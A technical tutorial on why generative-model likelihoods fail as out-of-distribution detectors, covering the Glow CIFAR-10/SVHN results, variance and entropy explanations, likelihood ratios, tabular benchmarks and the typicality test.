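# Building and testing out-of-distribution detectors after the failure of generative-model likelihoods

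## How generative models misjudge unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning system's training data. A classifier trained to sort photographs of animals and vehicles will still assign one of its labels to a photograph of a house number, often with high confidence, and a user cannot tell from the label alone that it is wrong. To catch such inputs, a detector computes a score from each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Inputs from the training source are in-distribution, and any other source of inputs to the detector, in use or in testing, is an out-distribution.

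One long-standing way to build a detector is to use a generative model, which models the probability distribution of the training data and can produce new samples from it. The model assigns a likelihood to any input, and unfamiliar inputs should receive low likelihoods. In 2018, researchers reported the surprising result that several leading kinds of generative model often assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones.

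### Models and their likelihoods

Suppose the training examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ come from some unknown distribution $p^*$. The builder picks a family of distributions $p(x;\theta)$, usually computed by a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and adjusts the parameters until the training examples are as probable as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n;\theta)$$

This is maximum-likelihood training. It is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution lies from the true one, because that divergence is the negative average log-likelihood minus a constant (the entropy of $p^*$) that the model cannot affect. The sum runs only over training examples, so it has no terms for house numbers or static. Away from the training examples, the density depends only on the requirement that the total probability equal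 one and on how the network's architecture happens to behave there.

For continuous data, $p(x;\theta)$ is a density, which can exceed one and gives a probability only when integrated over a region. Pixel values are whole numbers, so researchers add a little random noise to the images during training, which brings the density closer to a probability. They still call its logarithm a log-likelihood.

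Different families of generative models compute the likelihood in different ways. An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN for images, fixes an order for the pixel values and predicts each one from those before it. The chain rule of probability gives the exact likelihood as the product $\prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$.

A normalizing flow learns an invertible function $f$ that turns an image into a code $z$ of the same size, and training pushes the codes to look like simple Gaussian noise. Its likelihood is also exact:

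$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term measures how probable the code is as noise. The second, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches or squeezes space around $x$. It stops a flow from raising the likelihood just by squeezing every image into the peak of the Gaussian, because that squeezing lowers the volume term. Glow, the most important flow for what follows, stacks many layers that each copy half of the values unchanged and use them to compute a scaling and a shift for the other half. Small convolutions between these layers mix the channels.

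A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image from a hidden code, and its exact likelihood would require averaging over every possible code. A second network, the encoder $q(z \mid x)$, proposes plausible codes for a given image, and this yields a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)]$$

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step, have a similar bound, and a deterministic version of the denoising process allows a direct likelihood estimate. In flow matching, a closely related method, a network learns the velocity field $v$ that carries noise samples to data samples. *FlowGuard* (2026) describes this method and applies it to attacks on intrusion detectors in energy systems. To score an input $x$, one follows the field backwards to a noise sample $z_0$ and corrects for the change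 in volume along the way: $\log p(x) = \log p_0(z_0) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{tr}(\partial v/\partial z)\,dt$.

Log-likelihoods of images of different sizes are hard to compare, so researchers usually report results in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/D$, where $D$ is the number of input values. Lower means more likely. The score is roughly the number of bits per value that an ideal code based on the model would use to compress the image. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 levels of a pixel value would score 8.

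### Low density as an alarm

The use of likelihoods to flag unfamiliar inputs goes back to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Bishop was concerned that industrial users could not show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine service, and he identified novel inputs as an important potential source of errors. He proposed a way to measure novelty and demonstrated it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits him with the first proposal to use generative models for this purpose, with a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, formally state the rule that an input counts as normal if its density exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. The builder might choose $\lambda$ so that the normal region holds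 95% of the probability, in which case the false-alarm rate, the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags, is 5%.

A classifier's confidence is not enough to identify unfamiliar inputs, as a formula in Bishop's *Neural Networks* (1995) shows. For two Gaussian classes of equal variance, the probability of the first class is $1/(1+e^{-a})$, where $a$ increases linearly with the input. If the classes are equally common, centered at $+1$ and $-1$, and each have a variance of 1, then $a = 2x$. An input at $x = 10$ is far from both classes, but the formula puts it in the first class with a probability about two parts in a billion short of certainty. The density of the data at that point is about $5 \times 10^{-19}$ (both figures are calculated from this example). Bishop also discusses the reject option, which is to decline to classify when confidence is low. This catches inputs where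 the classes overlap, but not inputs that resemble neither class, which density models were supposed to catch.

Researchers usually evaluate such a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input as more anomalous than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate in-distribution inputs as the more anomalous ones.

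### The likelihoods that came out backwards

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption directly in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2019. They trained a small version of Glow on CIFAR-10 (32-by-32 colour photographs of things such as dogs, horses and trucks) and then scored images from SVHN (street photographs of house numbers). They repeated the test with grey-scale images, training on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and scoring MNIST (handwritten digits).

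| Glow's training data | Images scored | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training set | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test set | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform grey (every value 128) | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random values | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training set | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test set | 2.958 |
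| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test set | 1.833 |
| FashionMNIST | Uniform black (every value 0) | 0.339 |
| FashionMNIST | Random values | 8.686 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test set | 2.057 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test set | 1.262 |

Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, assigned house-number images from SVHN a higher likelihood than its own training images, by almost exactly one bit per dimension. The gap to the CIFAR-10 test images was slightly wider, at 1.075 bits. Multiplying that by the 3,072 values in each image gives a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. The same calculation for the clothing and digit images, which differ by 1.125 bits over 784 values, gives about 880 bits. Histograms of the log-likelihoods showed the whole SVHN set shifted towards higher values, so a few outliers do not explain the difference in averages. A detector that flags low-likelihood images would therefore do much worse than chance.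 *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC below 0.1 for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, which means such a detector would correctly order fewer than one in ten pairs of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

The table rules out overfitting as the main explanation, since the CIFAR-10 training and test images differ by less than a tenth of a bit per dimension. It also shows that a Glow trained on SVHN's house numbers needs 2.057 bits per dimension to encode new house numbers, while a Glow trained only on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles needs 2.389. Training on house numbers therefore saves about a third of a bit per dimension. Most of what lets a model encode SVHN images in few bits seems to be something that any model of natural images learns.

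The same effect appeared with other pairs of datasets. Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA. When trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, it gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with more categories) than to ImageNet. The margin was wide for SVHN and modest for the two CIFAR sets. Real NVP, an older flow architecture, also showed the effect. A PixelCNN and a VAE showed it on both the clothing–digits and the photographs–house-numbers pairs, even though these models compute or bound the likelihood in quite different ways. Nalisnick and colleagues left out generative adversarial networks because evaluating their likelihood was an open problem.

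Newer model families also misjudge unfamiliar inputs. *FlowGuard*, for instance, treats the direction of the likelihood score as something to calibrate for each model and dataset.

Flagging inputs whose likelihood is too high, rather than too low, does not work as a general rule because the effect is asymmetric. Glow trained on SVHN assigned CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than SVHN images, as originally expected, and Glow trained on MNIST did the same with FashionMNIST. Random static was also extremely unlikely under both models in the table. By contrast, a constant grey image, at 0.589 bits per dimension, was far more likely under the CIFAR-10 model than any set of real photographs the researchers tried.

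### Locating the cause inside the flow

A flow's likelihood combines the probability of an input's code under a Gaussian with a volume term, and the two can be examined separately. When Nalisnick and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the first term behaved more or less as expected, with slightly lower probabilities for the codes of SVHN's house numbers. The volume term was much higher for the house numbers and outweighed this difference. There was also a theoretical reason to suspect the volume term, because maximising it favours flows that are sensitive to small changes in their input, and regularisation methods have long penalised such sensitivity.

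A constant-volume version of Glow served as a control. Its layers could shift values but not scale them, and it kept the mixing convolutions. The volume term then depended only on the weights of those convolutions and was identical for every image, so it could not favour one dataset over another. This model still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to the CIFAR-10 training set. In ordinary Glow, SVHN's excess likelihood appeared in the volume term, but removing that term's influence did not remove the failure. Early stopping would not help either, because the likelihood curves for the two datasets never crossed while ordinary Glow was training. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models left the gap almost unchanged.

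### The variance argument

The constant-volume model is simple enough to analyse. Let $q$ be the out-distribution. The failure occurs when the average log-likelihood under $q$ exceeds the average under $p^*$. Expand $\log p(x)$ to second order around a point $x_0$:

$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^{T}(x-x_0) + \tfrac12 (x-x_0)^{T} H (x-x_0)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at $x_0$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the log-density curves. Now average over each distribution and subtract. The constant cancels. If both distributions have their mean at $x_0$, the gradient term vanishes as well, and what remains is

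$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12 \mathrm{Tr}\{H(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\}$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices of the two datasets. Around a peak the log-density curves downwards, so $H$ is negative, and a dataset with less spread loses less. For constant-volume Glow with a Gaussian code of variance $\sigma^2$, the expression reduces to a sum over the three colour channels:

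$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\,(V_{q,c} - V_{p^*,c})$$

The $\alpha_c$ come from the convolution weights, and $V$ is the variance of a channel summed over all pixel positions. SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, in the paper's phrase, and its measured values of $V$ are lower in every channel: 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Every difference is therefore negative, and since every $\alpha_c^2$ is at least zero, the minus sign in front makes the total positive. The formula thus predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights training finds. Replacing the Gaussian with another log-concave density, such as the Laplace or logistic, would not change the sign.

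This argument explains several of the observations. Swapping the two datasets flips the sign, which explains the asymmetry. ImageNet has the largest variance of the colour datasets and, as expected, a model trained on it rated the others as more likely, SVHN most of all. A uniform grey image has no spread around the middle of the range, so its likelihood should be high. If the argument is right, pulling every pixel value towards 128, which greys the image and shrinks its variance, should also raise the likelihood, and it did for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

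The derivation has limits, though, and Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude. A second-order expansion is accurate only near $x_0$, but real images lie far from the average image. The means of the two datasets are only roughly equal, differing by up to almost 38 pixel levels in a single dimension. The final formula holds for constant-volume flows but not for ordinary Glow, whose scaling layers add curvature. It also treats both covariance matrices as diagonal, which ignores the correlation between neighbouring pixels in photographs.

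*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (Just and Ghosal, 2019) challenges the assumption that comparing variances one dimension at a time can establish that one dataset lies inside another. A ball in the hole of a ring has the same mean as the ring and less variance along every axis, but the two don't overlap. Just and Ghosal also fitted a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to CIFAR-10. Its average log-likelihood was about 5,060 for CIFAR-10 test images and about −199,300 for SVHN images, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 1.0.

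The second-order expansion is exact for a Gaussian, so this result is consistent with the general trace formula and shows how much the off-diagonal entries can matter. A dataset can vary less than the training data at each pixel and still have a very low likelihood if it differs from the training data in some combination of pixels that hardly varies in training. The variance argument therefore explains well why constant-volume Glow fails on these datasets, but explains less well why likelihoods fail in general. The gap that Just and Ghosal report is enormous and comes from a preprint, so a builder would want to reproduce it before depending on it. On clothing against digits, the same Gaussian reached an AUROC of only 0.865, and a much more flexible flow scored 0.5, no better than guessing.

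Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that the models they tested capture low-level statistics of images more than what the images depict. They also allowed that the problem might be a fundamental limit of likelihoods in high dimensions, and they did not conclude that the behaviour is a defect of deep generative models. They recommended caution when deploying such models on unfamiliar inputs or in user-facing systems that have no other protection. They called for research on how generative models are evaluated, and suggested that a remedy might come from better inductive biases (the assumptions built into an architecture), training procedures and uncertainty estimates.

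## Deciding what the detector must catch

An out-of-distribution detector has to separate two distributions, and the training data describes only one of them. If a model trained on animals and vehicles assigns higher likelihoods to house numbers, a better model of animals and vehicles is therefore only part of the remedy. The builder also has to describe the out-distribution. Builders who flag low likelihoods have already done this, usually without noticing.

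### The best possible score

Suppose the builder knows both densities exactly: $p^*(x)$ for the training source and $q(x)$ for the outliers. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result of statistical testing, gives the best score:

$$r(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p^*(x)}$$

Flagging inputs whose ratio $r$ exceeds a threshold catches at least as many outliers as any other rule with the same false-alarm rate. This holds at every false-alarm rate, so $r$ has the highest possible AUROC, as does any score that ranks inputs in the same order.

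In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) work out when the training density alone produces that order. The ratio $r$ must rise whenever $p^*$ falls, so $q$ must be equal at any two inputs where $p^*$ is equal. A uniform $q$, which spreads outliers evenly over the input space, meets this condition because $r$ is then a constant divided by $p^*$. Bishop had already interpreted the density threshold as assuming a uniform $q$ in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Some other out-distributions also work. For example, if the training data follow a standard normal distribution and the outliers follow a wider one with the same centre, the ratio grows with distance from the centre, so the training density again gives the right order.

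For images, the uniform assumption means that outliers look like static, because that is what an image drawn uniformly from all possible images looks like. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned static extremely low likelihood. A likelihood threshold on pixels therefore detects static well, but few users need to detect static.

A detector's designer has to choose which out-distributions it should catch, because no score works against all of them. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that any score computed from a single input does no better than guessing against some out-distribution, provided that different inputs can share a score. They construct such an out-distribution by keeping the distribution of scores unchanged and altering which inputs occur at each score.

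In one example, the training source has two independent standard normal coordinates. Each outlier starts as a point drawn from this source, and if its coordinates have opposite signs, the sign of the second is flipped. The flip changes neither the point's distance from the centre nor its density, so a density score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The ratio of outlier density to training density, which is the best possible score, would reach 0.75, because half of the training points have opposite signs and no outlier does (calculated from the example). In a second version, every outlier moves onto a diagonal line at its original distance from the centre. The density score still does no better than guessing, but a detector built for that line would make no errors.

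A more accurate density model can be worse at detection. To test this with a known true density, Zhang and colleagues treated a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true source and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second Glow was less accurate, at 3.67 bits per dimension on new samples against 3.45 for the original. Yet it separated those samples from CelebA's portraits slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96, because its errors lowered the likelihood of the portraits more than that of the samples. The gain is small and comes from one pair of datasets, but it illustrates why builders should not choose between detectors by how well they fit the training data.

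### A perfect density in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They start from the principle that whether something is anomalous should depend on the thing itself, not on the coordinates used to record it. With unlimited data and a perfect model, an invertible change of coordinates should therefore leave the detector's decisions unchanged. A density threshold violates this principle because a change of coordinates divides the density at each point by how much it stretches space there. The volume term in a flow makes the same correction.

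A quantity $z$ with a standard normal distribution can also be recorded as its exponential, $x = e^z$, or as its cumulative probability $u$, the share of the distribution below $z$.

| Scale | First point | Density there | Second point | Density there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0 | 0.399 | −1 | 0.242 |
| $x = e^z$ | 1 | 0.399 | 0.368 | 0.658 |
| $u$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.159 | 1 |

The second point is more suspicious on the first scale, but the first point is more suspicious on the exponential scale. Both points have the same density on the cumulative scale. All three densities are exact, and each scale carries the same information.

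Le Lan and Dinh prove much more general versions of this. For a strictly positive density on a convex region, one can make the density equal almost any continuous positive score at every point by switching to new coordinates, and only one coordinate has to change. In two or more dimensions, one can also swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Training a flow to turn its data into Gaussian codes therefore does not determine which inputs end up near the centre of the Gaussian.

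These results prove that an accurate density is not enough without some assumption about the representation, but not that pixel coordinates caused the failure on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Le Lan and Dinh construct their transformations to defeat the detector, and they acknowledge that people rarely design input features that way. In practice, they worry that ordinary processing, such as camera tuning or downsampling, changes densities in ways nobody has examined. The argument also applies only to continuous data, because relabelling discrete values does not change their probabilities. However, someone still has to choose how to discretize the data.

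Zhang and colleagues object that if the training source can never produce a house number, its true density is zero at every house-number image, and no change of coordinates can raise that above the positive density of a training image. A model that learned the true density exactly would then separate the two datasets perfectly. Le Lan and Dinh reply that any Gaussian noise in the images, however slight, makes the density positive everywhere. The disagreement is hard to settle with data, because no finite sample can show that a source would never produce a certain image. It matters less for building a detector, because a trained flow assigns positive density to every image anyway.

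The ratio $r$ does not have this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies $q$ and $p^*$ by the same factor. Suppose the outliers in the example are uniform between $z=-3$ and $z=3$, with a density of 1/6. The ratio is 0.418 at the first point and 0.689 at the second, on all three scales. Outliers that are uniform in $z$ are not uniform in $x$, so an assumption of uniform outliers must specify the coordinates. Thresholding the density in particular coordinates amounts to assuming that outliers are uniform in those coordinates.

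The builder can use prior knowledge either to state $q$ explicitly or to choose features in which the relevant outliers are plausibly spread out. For a camera that inspects metal parts, those features might include the shape of the edges but not the brightness of the lamp. Le Lan and Dinh point out that discarding irrelevant features is not enough, since stretching the relevant ones can still reorder the densities. The builder also needs some idea of how the anomalies are distributed over the relevant features.

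### Why simple data can score high

With the coordinates fixed, there is still the question of why the errors so often favour simple images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, answer it by splitting the average log-likelihood into two parts. Write $p$ for the model's density, and add and subtract $\log q(x)$ inside the average over outliers:

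$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x)] - \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ measures how badly the model describes the outliers, which is what a detector should respond to. The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied and unpredictable the outliers are among themselves, and has nothing to do with the model. The same split for the training source gives $-H(p^*) - \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$. Outliers therefore score higher on average whenever

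$$H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) < H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

A perfect model can give outliers a higher average log-likelihood than training data even when the divergence is large. In the simplest form of the variance argument, the training data have 3,072 independent Gaussian values with a variance of 1, and the outliers have the same mean but a variance of 0.25. The divergence is about 977 nats (units of natural logarithm), but the outliers' entropy is about 2,129 nats lower, so their average log-likelihood is 1,152 nats higher.

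Outliers can have a higher average log-likelihood than training inputs without most of them scoring higher. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often they do. If the difference in log-likelihood between a random outlier and a random training input has mean $\mu > 0$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the outlier scores higher with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the Gaussian example, $\sigma^2$ is 1,632, so the outlier scores higher in at least 99.8% of pairs. The best ratio would still separate the two sources almost perfectly, because the outliers lie much closer to the centre.

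The Glow results in the previous section allow a rough check on real images. The model trained on house numbers encodes new house numbers in about a third of a bit less per dimension than the model trained on CIFAR-10, or about 1,020 bits less per image. Since no model's average code length can be shorter than the entropy, the CIFAR-10 model's divergence from the house numbers is at least about 1,020 bits per image. The house numbers score well under the CIFAR-10 model despite this considerable mismatch.

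We cannot tell from the same numbers whether entropy is the whole explanation. CIFAR-10's average under the model is the sum of its entropy and the model's error, and nobody knows how much each contributes. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem leave the comparison to future work because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, and they concede that poor model fit may also contribute. If the two datasets never overlapped and the model were perfect, the divergence would be infinite, so the house numbers would score infinitely badly.

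Zhang and colleagues favour poor fit as the explanation, and they show that a small misfit is enough. If a source produces a million different images with equal probability and never produces 10,000 others, a model that shifts just 1% of its probability onto those 10,000 gives each of them a higher probability than any real image. Its average log-likelihood on real images falls by only 0.01, from about −13.82 to −13.83, and 99% of its samples are still genuine, so the builder would not notice the problem from either.

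*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* tests the entropy account by adding random noise to only the SVHN images, which raises their entropy. For Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, the AUROC rose from very low values to nearly 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. This fits the prediction, but the noise also makes the images less like natural photographs, so entropy is not the only thing that changed. The method is not usable as a detector in this form, because the experimenters had to know which images were the outliers before adding noise.

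The decomposition gives another reason to prefer ratios. $H(q)$ appears in both models' average log-likelihoods, so subtracting the second model's from the first's cancels it and leaves only the difference between the two divergences. Practical versions differ mainly in how they obtain the second model.

### Where raw likelihood is good enough

Most of the evidence so far comes from images, but many detectors work on tables of measurements. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested NICE, a simple constant-volume flow, on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public benchmark for anomaly detection. They trained it on half of each dataset's normal records and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. Its AUROC averaged 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods they compared; the next best averaged 0.836.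 Its AUROC was below 0.6 on five datasets and below 0.5 on only one, *yeast* (0.465).

Kim and colleagues' claim that the failure is rare partly depends on their definition. They count likelihood as failing only if a large share of competing detectors beat it, each by more than a set margin. *Yeast* does not meet this definition because, although 7 of the 13 competitors beat the flow, one did so by only 0.0002. The definition is meant to separate a fault of likelihoods from a dataset that is hard for all detectors, and most competitors did score below 0.5 on *yeast*. That is reasonable for a study of causes, but a detector that ranks inputs backwards is no more useful to its builder because others do the same. For deployment, the more useful finding is that the AUROC fell below 0.5 on one of the 47 datasets.

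The average of 0.858 is probably optimistic for a new application, because Kim and colleagues chose one configuration for each method by maximising its average AUROC over the same benchmark datasets. This treats the competing methods alike, but it requires labelled anomalies, which a builder may not have. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reports less encouraging results from an earlier and smaller test. The test used flows trained on one class of records from two physics datasets, with the other class as outliers. The outliers received lower likelihoods on average, but the likelihoods of the two classes overlapped heavily and the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.88.

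Kim and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference from images. One is size, since most ADBench tables have fewer than 100 features and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If each feature contributes a little to a backwards gap, the total grows with the number of features. In the Gaussian example above, ten features would give a gap of 3.75 nats instead of 1,152. To test this on images, they compressed CIFAR-100 and SVHN to fewer components and trained on CIFAR-100. The AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30, which is much better but still backwards. Low dimension thus seems to make the failure less severe without preventing it. High dimension need not cause a failure either, as the flow reached 0.875 on the largest ADBench table, which has 1,555 features.

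Their other explanation is that columns in a table are less tightly related than neighbouring pixels. They estimated the number of directions in which the data vary, as a share of the number of recorded values. The share was at most 2% for four image datasets, and between 39% and 81% for the four tables listed as examples. This supports the explanation but does not rule out others, because the tables also differ from images in size and in the kind of anomaly they contain. Many tabular anomalies may be more scattered than normal records, in which case low density is the right signal to use, for the reason given earlier. Kim and colleagues note that the relevant entropies are unknown for real tables.

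Raw likelihood is therefore a sensible first detector for tables with up to a few dozen loosely related columns, especially if the anomalies of concern are noisier or more extreme than normal records. It is a poor choice when anomalies may be unusually regular, such as a sensor stuck at a typical value. The study also leaves out raw genomic data, which can have tens of thousands of strongly correlated features and resembles images in that respect.

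### A specification for the builder

Before choosing a detector, the builder can write down four things that together describe the out-distribution and how inputs from it will reach the detector. The metal-parts camera serves as an example.

1. **Which shifts matter.** A part of an unfamiliar type is a semantic shift, a change in what the image depicts. A new lamp is a covariate shift, a change in how the camera records it. If the classifier behind the detector copes with the new lamp, flagging every image after the change is a nuisance. If the classifier fails under the new lamp, the same flags are correct. The builder should test the classifier under each shift before deciding.

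2. **What each error costs.** Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of inputs are outliers, a false alarm costs $C_F$ and a miss costs $C_M$. The cheapest rule flags an input when $r(x) > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}$. If one part in 1,000 is of an unfamiliar type and missing it costs 100 times as much as an unnecessary inspection, the threshold is about 10. If misses cost 1,000 times as much, it is about 1. Real detectors only approximate $r$, but even rough costs show which false-alarm rates are worth testing.

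3. **Whether inputs come singly or in batches.** In the sign-flipping example of Zhang and colleagues, one outlier looks unremarkable, since half of all training points also have coordinates with matching signs. Twenty independent training points in a row would all match only about once in a million times. A batch test could therefore catch a changed lamp, which affects every image, long before any single image looks odd. It would be much less use against one strange part among hundreds of normal ones, or where the system must act on each image at once.

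4. **Which outlier examples exist.** The factory may have kept rejected parts or photographs taken under an old lamp. The builder should record how each example was collected and which kinds are missing, and set some kinds aside entirely for testing, because a detector tuned on scratches may not notice a part from another machine. If there are no examples, the builder still has to guess what the outliers will look like, and a written guess is one that colleagues on the factory floor can correct.

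## Tests that need only the trained model

A developer with only one trained generative model and no examples of outliers can still change how the detector uses the model's output to decide which inputs to flag. The simplest change is to flag inputs with unusually high or unusually low likelihoods. Other tests measure properties besides likelihood, such as the shape of the density around an input or the noise that a normalizing flow maps it to.

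### Where samples fall

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, shows why a very high likelihood can be suspicious. Its log-density is highest at the origin and falls by half the squared distance from it. That squared distance averages 3,072 for random samples, so a typical sample's log-density is about 1,536 nats lower than the origin's, or 0.72 bits per dimension. Yet more than 99.9% of samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the origin, close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$.

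Samples almost never fall near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by $2^{3072}$, while the density at the origin is only about $2^{2216}$ times the density at the typical distance. A ball of half the typical radius therefore holds at most about $2^{-856}$ of the probability (all figures calculated from the Gaussian).

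Information theorists call the region where samples do fall the typical set. It contains the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of its average, the entropy $H$. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the condition is

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right| \le \epsilon$$

Large batches drawn from $p$ almost always satisfy the typicality condition, by the law of large numbers. For the Gaussian, single samples also nearly always satisfy it with a margin of about 120 nats, because the log-density is a sum over thousands of independent values and so stays relatively close to its mean. The log-density at the origin is 1,536 nats away from that mean, so the origin fails the test.

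*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed that deep generative models fail as detectors because an input can have high density but lie outside the typical set. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns high density to images of house numbers but never generates anything like them, and the FashionMNIST model never generates an all-black image. If this explanation is right, a detector should test for typicality instead of density.

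### The typicality test

Nobody can derive the typical set of a neural network directly, so the test estimates it from data. The builder does most of the work before deployment:

1. Compute the average negative log-likelihood of the training images, as an estimate of the entropy.
2. Choose a batch size $M$, and draw many batches of that size, with replacement, from in-distribution images held out of training.
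3. For each batch, compute the absolute difference between its average negative log-likelihood and the estimate from step 1.
4. Set the threshold at a high quantile of these differences, such as the 99th percentile.
5. In use, compute the same difference for each new batch and flag the whole batch if it exceeds the threshold.

With $M=1$, the test is a two-sided threshold on the likelihood of a single input. Larger batches make the test more sensitive because random variation in the batch average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$, while a shift in the mean stays the same size.

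Nalisnick and colleagues tried the test with Glow, using 50 resampled batches to set each threshold. The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged. NotMNIST consists of letters in many typefaces.

| Glow's training data | Source of the batches | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (false alarms) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
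| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |

The typical-set test detected every batch of house numbers when batches had ten images. An ordinary t-test for a difference in average log-likelihood did about as well, detecting 44% of batches of two images and 100% of batches of ten, so the gain comes mostly from averaging and from flagging averages that are too high as well as too low. The typical set motivates the test, but the test only compares averages.

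This also means the test cannot detect outliers whose average log-likelihood equals that of the training data, however large the batch. Glow trained on CelebA portraits came close to this case, since its likelihoods for portraits and for both CIFAR datasets peaked at nearly the same value. The CIFAR averages were even closer to the training average than the average for new portraits was. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of 150-image batches from CIFAR-100.

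Step 1 also has a drawback, because training images usually score slightly better than new ones, by 0.078 bits per dimension for the original CIFAR-10 Glow. The threshold cannot fall much below that difference, even with large batches, so the test will miss outlier batches whose average score is closer than that to the training average. Averaging over held-out images instead removes the problem. Sampling from the model is a worse substitute. When Nalisnick and colleagues estimated the entropy that way, the test with the FashionMNIST Glow detected none of the NotMNIST batches, even with 25 images in each.

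### What batches cost

The same averaging that reveals outliers also reveals errors in the model. In *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) measured this on five tabular datasets using probabilistic circuits, which are generative models built from sums and products of simple distributions. They set the typicality test to a false-alarm rate of 5%, using samples from the model as the reference for normal data. On new batches from the model, the rate stayed near 5% for every batch size. On real held-out data, it was 5% for single records, 9% for batches of 100 and 75% for batches of 1,000.

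Bhumika K and colleagues propose comparing likelihoods at many points inside the circuit instead of only at the final one. This lowered the false-alarm rate for batches of 1,000 to 18%, but the rate was 82% on full-resolution images of digits. A more elaborate statistic can therefore pick up more of the model's own errors.

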